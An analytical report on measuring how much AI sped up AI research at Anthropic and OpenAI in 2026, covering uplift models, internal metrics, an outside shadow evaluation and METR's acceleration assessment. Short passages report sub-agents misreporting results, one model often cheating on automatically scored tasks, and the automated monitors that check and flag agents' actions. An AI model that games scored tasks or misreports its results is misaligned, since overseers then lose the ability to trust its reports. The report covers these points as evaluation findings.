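If a 40-hour project includes 20 hours of coding, making the coding eight times as fast cuts it to 2.5 hours. The whole project then takes 22.5 hours, a speed-up of 40 / 22.5, or about 1.8. The speed-up can't exceed 2 however fast the coding gets, because the other 20 hours of work remain.

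Making coding 16 times as fast instead of eight would therefore save only another 1.25 hours, while cutting a quarter of the other work would save five. If the agent's code needs five more hours of review, the project's overall speed-up falls from 1.8 to about 1.5, and if it needs 20 more hours, the project takes longer than it would without AI.

Amdahl's law assumes the project stays the same. But once people can produce code easily, they may choose different projects or do the same project in a way that uses more code.

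### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

In July 2026 Kwa tried to account for this when he estimated how much AI had helped researchers at Anthropic. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Under strict Amdahl conditions, each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding was half the job, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, even if writing it took no time. So either research can use more code per idea, or much of the new code is nearly worthless.

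Kwa mostly assumes that research can use the extra code. A team testing a data filter could run 20 versions of it instead of thinking hard about which one to try. He uses a standard economic formula, in which β is the share of time that went into coding before AI:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

If β is one half and code rises eightfold while other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This exceeds Amdahl's limit of 2 because extra code can partly make up for the lack of extra thinking.

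Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, which is higher when one can more easily replace the other. At zero, the two must be used in fixed proportions.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour needed to explain eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
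| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code easily replaces other work, people spend more time coding because AI has made it faster, and those extra hours account for part of the eightfold rise in code output. If it doesn't, they spend less time coding and more on whatever now limits their progress. The estimated uplift is nearly the same in both cases, partly by coincidence. Kwa shows that the effect of the elasticity almost cancels out when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to eight.

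The estimate depends much more on β, which Kwa set at one half after asking people what seemed reasonable. The same formula gives an uplift of about 1.9 if coding was 30% of the job and 4.3 if it was 70%.

Kwa's estimate also depends on the value of the code. He got an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 when he assumed that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. Correcting for the extra lines lowers his estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, because most of Anthropic's increase came after AI was already writing most of its code. His overall guess is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

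Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed. One suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code, for which Kwa's formula gives an uplift of only 1.6.

Commenters on the article raised other objections:

- Much of the new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code. Writing it makes business sense for Anthropic but doesn't necessarily advance research.
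- Staff may write more code partly because it is an easy number to count and the company publicises it.
- A developer who uses agents said that good product ideas were now the main bottleneck. The team could test ideas more cheaply but found good ones about as often as before.
- Kwa infers from the eightfold rise that code must replace other work fairly well. One could just as well start from the belief that it doesn't, and conclude that people are spending their time badly.

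Demirer and colleagues provide some support for the last objection. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each step of software production. At that value, AI would have to make coding about 270 times as fast to produce eight times as much code under Kwa's equations, which is implausible. Research may be more flexible than software production, and Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised. Still, their estimate makes it more likely that much of Anthropic's extra code had little research value. An uplift between 1.5 and 2.5 seems more plausible than one near 3.

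### Self-reported uplift

Doing more of the work that AI speeds up also distorts self-reported speedups. Suppose a researcher still spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 on everything else, but now codes eight times as fast. Without AI, this week's code would have taken 160 hours and the other work 20, so the researcher could accurately report that the week's work would have taken 4.5 times as long. But the researcher would finish a typical week's work from before AI only 1.8 times as fast, and by Kwa's formula gets 2.8 times as much value from the week. An accurate report can therefore suggest a much larger gain in research than AI has produced.

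People's answers are often inaccurate too. In METR's first trial, developers thought their work took 80% as long with AI as without it, but it actually took 119% as long. They underestimated that percentage by a factor of about 1.5.

If people still overrate AI by that factor, the average gain of about two times that METR found in a later survey would really be about 1.3, and a reported fourfold gain would be about 2.7. The factor may well have changed since. Developers now have more experience with AI, and a large speed-up is easier to notice than a small one. But someone who hasn't written code by hand for a year, or who runs several agents at once, may struggle to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The trial shows that confident, experienced people can get even the direction of the effect wrong, but it doesn't show that all large self-reports are false, including the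 twelvefold gains that Anthropic's staff reported in autumn 2026.

This became a problem for safety claims in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model. In a review published in May 2026, METR found the evidence inadequate. It objected to the survey's small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer choices, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

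METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. It recommended larger and more detailed surveys and other measures that would give earlier warning. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the risk, long before it could fully automate that research.

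## 2026: what developers report from inside, and the research intern claim

In June 2026, soon after METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey, Anthropic published a much broader set of internal figures in *When AI builds itself*. In September, OpenAI published data about its own researchers and announced that it now had an automated research intern. Outsiders can't check most of these figures, and AI models graded some of the work behind them.

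### Code and experiments at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the remaining lines include code that other software generated. Google's figure is 75% of new code. The two percentages are hard to compare, since each company decides which code to include and when a line counts as the AI's.

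AI can write a large share of the code while raising productivity only a little. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code with very little value.

Anthropic's count of code per engineer is more informative. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than six of every eight. Most of this code is therefore additional, and its value depends on how useful the extra work was. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes were probably worth less to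 it than four years of an engineer's work. The company itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic also repeats one test for every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, though Anthropic doesn't say how fast a person could make it in a week.

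If the starting code took 52 minutes to train the small model, Opus 4 would cut that to about 17 minutes and Mythos Preview to one. The test measures how well a model improves a program when someone else has set the goal and the score is running time. AlphaEvolve is also good at this kind of work. The result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. As the company points out, the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and code that experts have already tuned can't be improved much. In METR's test on the model-training contest, where the code was already heavily optimised, Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5%. But Opus 4 and Mythos Preview were given the same task, so the rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up is good evidence that the models improved.

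Other measures cover skills that timing can't measure. One is the share of Claude Code sessions in which Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, this share rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Such work would normally take two or three days. However, only the method was open-ended, since anyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing. Another Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, so the 50-point rise also depends on that model's accuracy.

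Anthropic came closer to testing research judgement with 129 moments from real sessions, deliberately picked because the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Suggestions from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, were rated better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The advice would therefore help researchers most when they are already on the wrong track, which they usually don't realize at the time.

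### The R&D Automation Index

On 17 September, Anthropic introduced a prototype measure of how much of its research Claude does, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages. Its own models rated the work. The results for August 2026 were as follows:

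| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Nothing, or helps while a person does most of the work | Under 10% |
| 3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| 4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises | 26% |
| 5, autonomous | Identifies a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person | None |

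The share at level 4 was under 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* instead gives a starting point of 1% in March, which would make the rise faster.

A jump like this can come from a more gradual change, because the index moves a task up a level only when the task passes a threshold. Suppose people used to correct Claude five times during a typical task and now correct it twice. If a rater treats three or more corrections as close direction, the whole group of tasks moves from level 3 to level 4 at once. The ratings are also subjective, and a Claude model that rates Claude's work may miss mistakes that it tends to make too.

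The figure also doesn't mean that Anthropic needs a quarter less human labour, because people still supervise and approve the work at level 4. Even if the tasks at this level had once filled 26% of researchers' hours and now took no human time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. The much larger share of work at level 3 could add to that speed-up.

Supervision is also partly automatic. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action before it happens. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of the highest-priority cases to people. Employees also see the results of the tasks they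 assign, but they can't read everything that 30,000 agents do.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these numbers. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several other organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'.

### OpenAI's evidence for a research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. To qualify, a system must handle well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Most of OpenAI's evidence is about how much its researchers use coding agents.

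By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so each eight-hour human day was matched by about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent per researcher running around the clock. Before June, agents' total running time was lower than total human working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Running time includes failed attempts, and a model that did the same work in half the time would halve the figure.

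The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 a day of inference, the computing needed to run a model, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In January, the median researcher had used agents only modestly. The top tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for each user in the top tenth. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

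Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. That can't last long, because twelve more doublings would take the median researcher from $600 to about $2.5 million a day. The growth is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful. But they aren't spending their own money, so it doesn't show that the most recent additional spending was worth it.

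Researchers at OpenAI also ran more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. A researcher with twice as much computing power can run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from agents.

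Requests for help provide better evidence than spending on inference, which could rise because of work that nobody needed. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had technical problems. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. These changes suggest that agents removed a real bottleneck, since researchers probably wouldn't stop asking for help while their experiments remained broken.

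OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing, while technical help and monitoring of training runs increased notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share. These shares are limited evidence about who makes the decisions, because OpenAI measured the amount of text. An agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence, while the project's code may fill thousands of lines. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set the priorities and choose which results to pursue is better evidence.

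The most relevant data are the agents' success rates, which generally rose from January to July across several task lengths. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need for each task and judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may have removed many of the more open-ended ones. Agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. Over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

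OpenAI called its measurements preliminary. It believed that agents were meaningfully accelerating research, but said that the overall pace of progress would probably lag behind the measurements. It considered success rates more useful than the amount of code, but harder to validate. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, the same weekend, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki warned of new dangers from faster AI progress and called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. His warning makes the announcement harder to dismiss as advertising, but the measurements could still be weak even if OpenAI is sincere.

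### Whether the intern can handle tasks of a few days

How well the evidence supports the claim depends on how the intern is described. The usage figures and quieter help channels give fairly good support for the October 2025 version, an assistant that speeds up researchers.

The target had become more demanding by March, when Heaven described an "autonomous AI research intern" for tasks of a few days. The September definition still includes tasks of that length, but it drops "autonomous" and adds human direction. It also doesn't specify how many tasks must be that long or how often the system must succeed, so a system that completed a hundred one-hour tasks and a single three-day task could qualify.

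Three days of skilled work is about 24 hours, but OpenAI's written account gives an intervention figure only for tasks of four to eight hours, at most one working day. Suppose a 24-hour task has four six-hour parts, and an agent has a 50% chance of finishing each part without help. If the parts are independent, it would finish only one task in 16 without intervention. Real tasks don't divide so neatly, but the example shows why a result for one-day tasks can't simply be applied to three-day tasks.

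Agents have done some longer tasks. The crash that Claude resolved at Anthropic would normally have taken two or three days to fix. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with a smaller model's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's safety report on the new models, doesn't mention this contribution. A few such cases are enough to satisfy the September definition. But someone deciding whether to delegate a three-day job needs to know how often agents complete such jobs and how much help they need.

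OpenAI's intervention figure gives some support to Naam's claim that agents' time horizons on real research work are much shorter than METR's chart implies. Even if agents had succeeded at every four-to-eight-hour task, they would have done fewer than half without intervention. Their 50% horizon for working alone would then be below eight hours, while METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3. The real gap may be smaller, because researchers sometimes intervene when they change their minds, and because the figure covers six months in which the models improved. Naam's other claim, that these horizons are growing more slowly, is harder to assess from OpenAI's account, because success rates can rise at every task length whether the horizon grows quickly or slowly.

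OpenAI could also have judged itself generously. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the result. The problem extends across the industry. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that public information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. OpenAI itself thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

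OpenAI has probably met its own definition of a research intern, because it is easy to meet. Its published evidence doesn't show that the system can reliably do tasks that take a few days, or do them mostly alone.

### An outside test on unpublished research

Kirgis and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University, set a harder task in what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then had one of the paper's authors review the result as if for a leading conference. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewer has already spent months on the question. An ordinary conference review is less informative because reviewers often disagree, and because developers can submit many machine-written papers and report only the successes.

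The test used research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For the second, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. The alarm had to go off when a model became less accurate on new data, before anyone knew the correct answers. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own running costs and more for computing power.

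The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the five-day deadline by a day and asked for a more readable final draft. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

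Both reviewers clearly rejected the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The work went wrong afterwards, in several ways:

- The agents gave up on ideas too soon. On the personality question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the alarm question, it dropped six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then argued that no signal from inside the model could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, agreed that the signals it had tried don't work, but called the general conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy.
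- They responded poorly to criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly added caveats and made narrower claims, when they needed to redesign the experiments or start again.
- They stopped with resources left. Each used less than half of its $3,000, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer.
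- They lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Sub-agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had often cheated on METR's automatically scored tasks, also reported a negative result honestly when the team gave it the alarm question.

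That second run used OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether the first scaffold had held the agents back. GPT-5.6 Sol did find and use a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it made no novel contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and left nearly 100 hours unused. A better scaffold might still help, but the failures were not limited to one model or one set of tools.

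Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. If an agent had a 30% chance of producing an acceptable paper, the collaborators' median guess beforehand, it would still fail twice in a row 49% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, two failures in two attempts rule out only success rates above about 78%. The very low scores and the logs are stronger evidence, since the same kinds of failure appeared in both main runs, in two earlier trial runs and, in most respects, with GPT-5.6 Sol.

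The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. No person attempted the same questions in six days, so the test can't show how a human newcomer would have done. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Some of the test's designers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They disclose this, and released the reviews and most of the logs so that others can check their interpretation. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became locked into an early conclusion.

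The rejections don't contradict OpenAI's claim about the intern, because an intern works on well-defined tasks under human direction. If someone had told the agents which experiments to run, their engineering would probably have been good enough. The test is more relevant to the March 2028 target, since an automated AI researcher that carries out whole projects has to notice when an approach has failed and find a better one.

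How much this weakness slows AI progress depends on how much of that progress needs open-ended research. Anthropic argues that most advances are incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Kirgis and colleagues accept that companies might automate much of AI development without the skills tested in their study. Anthropic's April 2026 project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one shows how well agents can do when they have a score to improve. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work for about $18,000, although the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. After every experiment, those agents could measure how much of the gap remained.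 The agents working on the two unpublished questions had to judge for themselves whether a failed experiment ruled out an idea or had only tested it badly.

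## Autumn 2026: evidence that AI is speeding up AI development

Counts of code, experiments and delegated tasks measure how much work AI does inside a company, but not whether the company's models improve faster as a result. Two assessments in September 2026 addressed that question, and both reached cautious conclusions.

Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops in which AI speeds up research, and the research produces better AI, were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. A loop sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. Suppose a 10% improvement speeds up research enough to yield a further 5%, which yields 2.5%, and so on. The gains shrink each round and add up to about 20%. If the first 10% instead yielded 11%, and that yielded 12.1%, the gains would keep growing. As the first example shows, AI could still be speeding up research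 considerably even if the loops are not self-sustaining.

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released that month, did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. However, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

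METR was already examining Anthropic's internal data when both documents came out. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, the data Anthropic shared included measurements from each stage of training, the computing power used for each stage, scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

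Most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence METR could publish was the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. Such an index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that rates students and exam questions together. It puts models and benchmarks on one scale, according to the technical notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so a model can get a score without taking every test. In the usual form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

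expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The S-shaped function σ is the same one METR uses for time horizons. Take an invented benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, one with 160 would score 73%, one with 170 would score 88% and one with 180 would score 95%. The last ten points of capability add only seven percentage points to the score, so the index needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks to measure the newest models well.

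Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is equivalent to Anthropic making between one and a half and nearly three years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year.

Unreleased models matter a lot to this result. METR had scores for three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview in April, and then returned to its old pace.

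Results from later models help to distinguish a lasting increase in the pace of progress from a one-time jump. If a hypothetical index that had been gaining 10 points a year doubled its pace in October 2025, it would gain 10 points by April 2026 and 20 by October. If it jumped 5 points once and then kept its old pace, it would also gain 10 points by April, but only 15 by October. Data that stop in April can't distinguish the two. The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because METR included the newer models.

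### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more and more computing power, but this was also true before the acceleration, so the earlier rate of progress already included the effect of such increases.

That makes the result harder to explain without AI. METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely. New ideas get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so going much faster would take a remarkable increase in some other input. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could start an acceleration, but they don't explain why it lasted, according to Rodriguez's summary of METR's reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* A single breakthrough improves the models once. Sustaining a faster pace requires something that contributes more each month, as AI labour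 does when each new model is a better assistant to researchers than the last.

METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. The simplest reading is that this is a share of the increase, so if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7. AI's share had grown over time, and METR thought other causes had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

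The public case for the 80% figure is much weaker than the case for the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure. In addition, METR's published statement about computing power is about training, so it doesn't rule out that a larger supply of chips for experiments contributed.

Anthropic's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant. They told METR that fully autonomous contributions had played a smaller part so far, with some signs that this would change soon. So a company can apparently approach twice its old pace with systems that still need people to direct them, without anything like OpenAI's 2028 target. METR (2026) had warned of this in May when it criticised Anthropic's February risk report.

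METR also looked for anything likely to stop further progress within 12 months, such as a shortage of data, of chips for training or experiments, or of better algorithms. It found no significant bottleneck, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of several possible bottlenecks had changed more than once as it got more detailed information. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

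### Redactions and other limits

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say where Anthropic had removed something, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

Mowshowitz infers from this that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, since METR's staff reached their conclusion after seeing all of it. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Chan and Huamani also mention disagreement within METR's team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Readers who trust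 METR can accept "about two" as the view of well-informed people, but they have little besides the AECI to check the figure against.

The AECI result is less stable than its confidence interval suggests. Different choices in the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. A factor of 1.4 would still be a real acceleration, though much smaller than a doubling, while 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from no change.

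The choice of baseline is one reason to suspect that 1.9 is too high. METR considered it possible that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would inflate the acceleration. For example, suppose an index rose by 9 points a year in that period and now rises by 17. The acceleration is then 1.9, but it would be only 1.4 if measured against a normal rate of 12 points a year.

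Public data for the whole industry show no such change. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its public index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 works out to about 16 points a year, at most slightly faster.

Both trends could be correct. The public index follows whichever developer is ahead, so a company that used to trail can speed up before the leading score changes much. The index also leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models. If those models are as far ahead as METR's data imply, and Anthropic releases them or their successors, the public trend should steepen noticeably in 2027. If it doesn't, probably either Anthropic was catching up or Anthropic's own index exaggerated the gains.

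METR's conclusion is also limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks, and models may be improving more slowly at messier work. Experiments by Kirgis and colleagues on unpublished research questions suggest this, since the agents did the engineering well but made poor decisions about what to try next. Scores on an index of gradable tasks could start rising twice as fast even if models' ability to choose good experiments improved no faster than before.

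METR also gives reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had recently risen again, so an average over the whole year would understate the pace in October. More automation could speed up development further. And growth in the AECI had sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic invited the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might well welcome news of faster progress. The same news also supported its chief executive's call for the industry to slow down and brought the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic therefore had conflicting interests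 in the result, and METR's criticism of the company's August report makes it unlikely that METR simply wrote what Anthropic wanted.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, replied the same day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would have shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that METR worries about.

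This is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods but a weaker one for hiding the size of an effect, although publishing some numbers may reveal the method. Letting someone outside the company see the numbers in confidence could avoid this problem. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood in relation to its safety policy.

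### The labour behind a doubling

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only its public version, estimated the size of that speedup. She used Redwood's formula relating uplift and acceleration to calculate uplift from acceleration, instead of the reverse, with slightly different numbers and one addition.

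Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and what Anthropic has called "compute multipliers", meaning better algorithms that get more out of the same chips. As in Redwood's formula, faster researchers speed up only the algorithms. If algorithms supply a share s of normal progress and improve x times as fast as before, then

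overall pace = s × x + (1 − s)

For the overall pace of progress to double, algorithms must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as before, where s is the share of progress they supply. That is 2.5 times as fast if they supply two thirds of progress, and three times as fast if they supply half. This is the range Cotra gives.

Her next step is from algorithms to people. Redwood gave labour slightly more weight than computing power for experiments, while Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

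x = (labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

Both inputs are measured relative to what they would have been without the speed-up. If experiment compute stays on its old path, it equals 1 and labour must equal x squared, so an x of 2.5 requires 6.25 times the labour. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for x, which gives an uplift of four to nine times.

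She uses "labour" to mean serial uplift, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed for everyone else. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research that much by hiring more people, no matter how many.

The result depends heavily on how large the acceleration was to begin with. The table applies the two formulas to different answers from METR's assessment:

| Overall pace compared with before | Uplift needed if algorithms supply two thirds of progress | Uplift needed if they supply half |
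|---|---|---|
| 1.3, the low figure that would not surprise METR | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.4, with all developers' models | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 1.72, AI's part of an acceleration to 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| 1.9, METR's AECI estimate | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 2, Cotra's starting point | 6.3 | 9 |
| 3, the high figure that would not surprise METR | 16 | 25 |

The required uplift depends just as much on labour's exponent. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, doubling the overall pace requires an uplift of 6.3 with an exponent of 0.5, 3.7 with 0.7, and 21 with 0.3. Redwood considered that whole range somewhat plausible, and nobody has measured the exponent well. A company where researchers mostly wait for chips would have a low exponent, so it would need a very large uplift to double its pace.

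Cotra adds that ideas get harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power offset this and kept progress steady. When AI speeds up research, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, but staff and computing power grow only as fast as before. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace.

Suppose that the combined research input used to grow by 20% a year, just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. If they now improve 2.5 times as fast, a year of research uses up two and a half years of ideas. To sustain that pace, the input has to grow by a factor of 1.2^2.5, or 1.58, over the year. Hiring and new chips supply only 1.2, so AI has to cover the remaining factor of 1.31. Since labour counts for only half of the input, the uplift must rise by the square of that, or 1.73. An initial uplift of 6.25 would have to reach 10.8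 by the end of the year. If the input had previously needed to grow by 50% a year, the uplift would have to reach 21.

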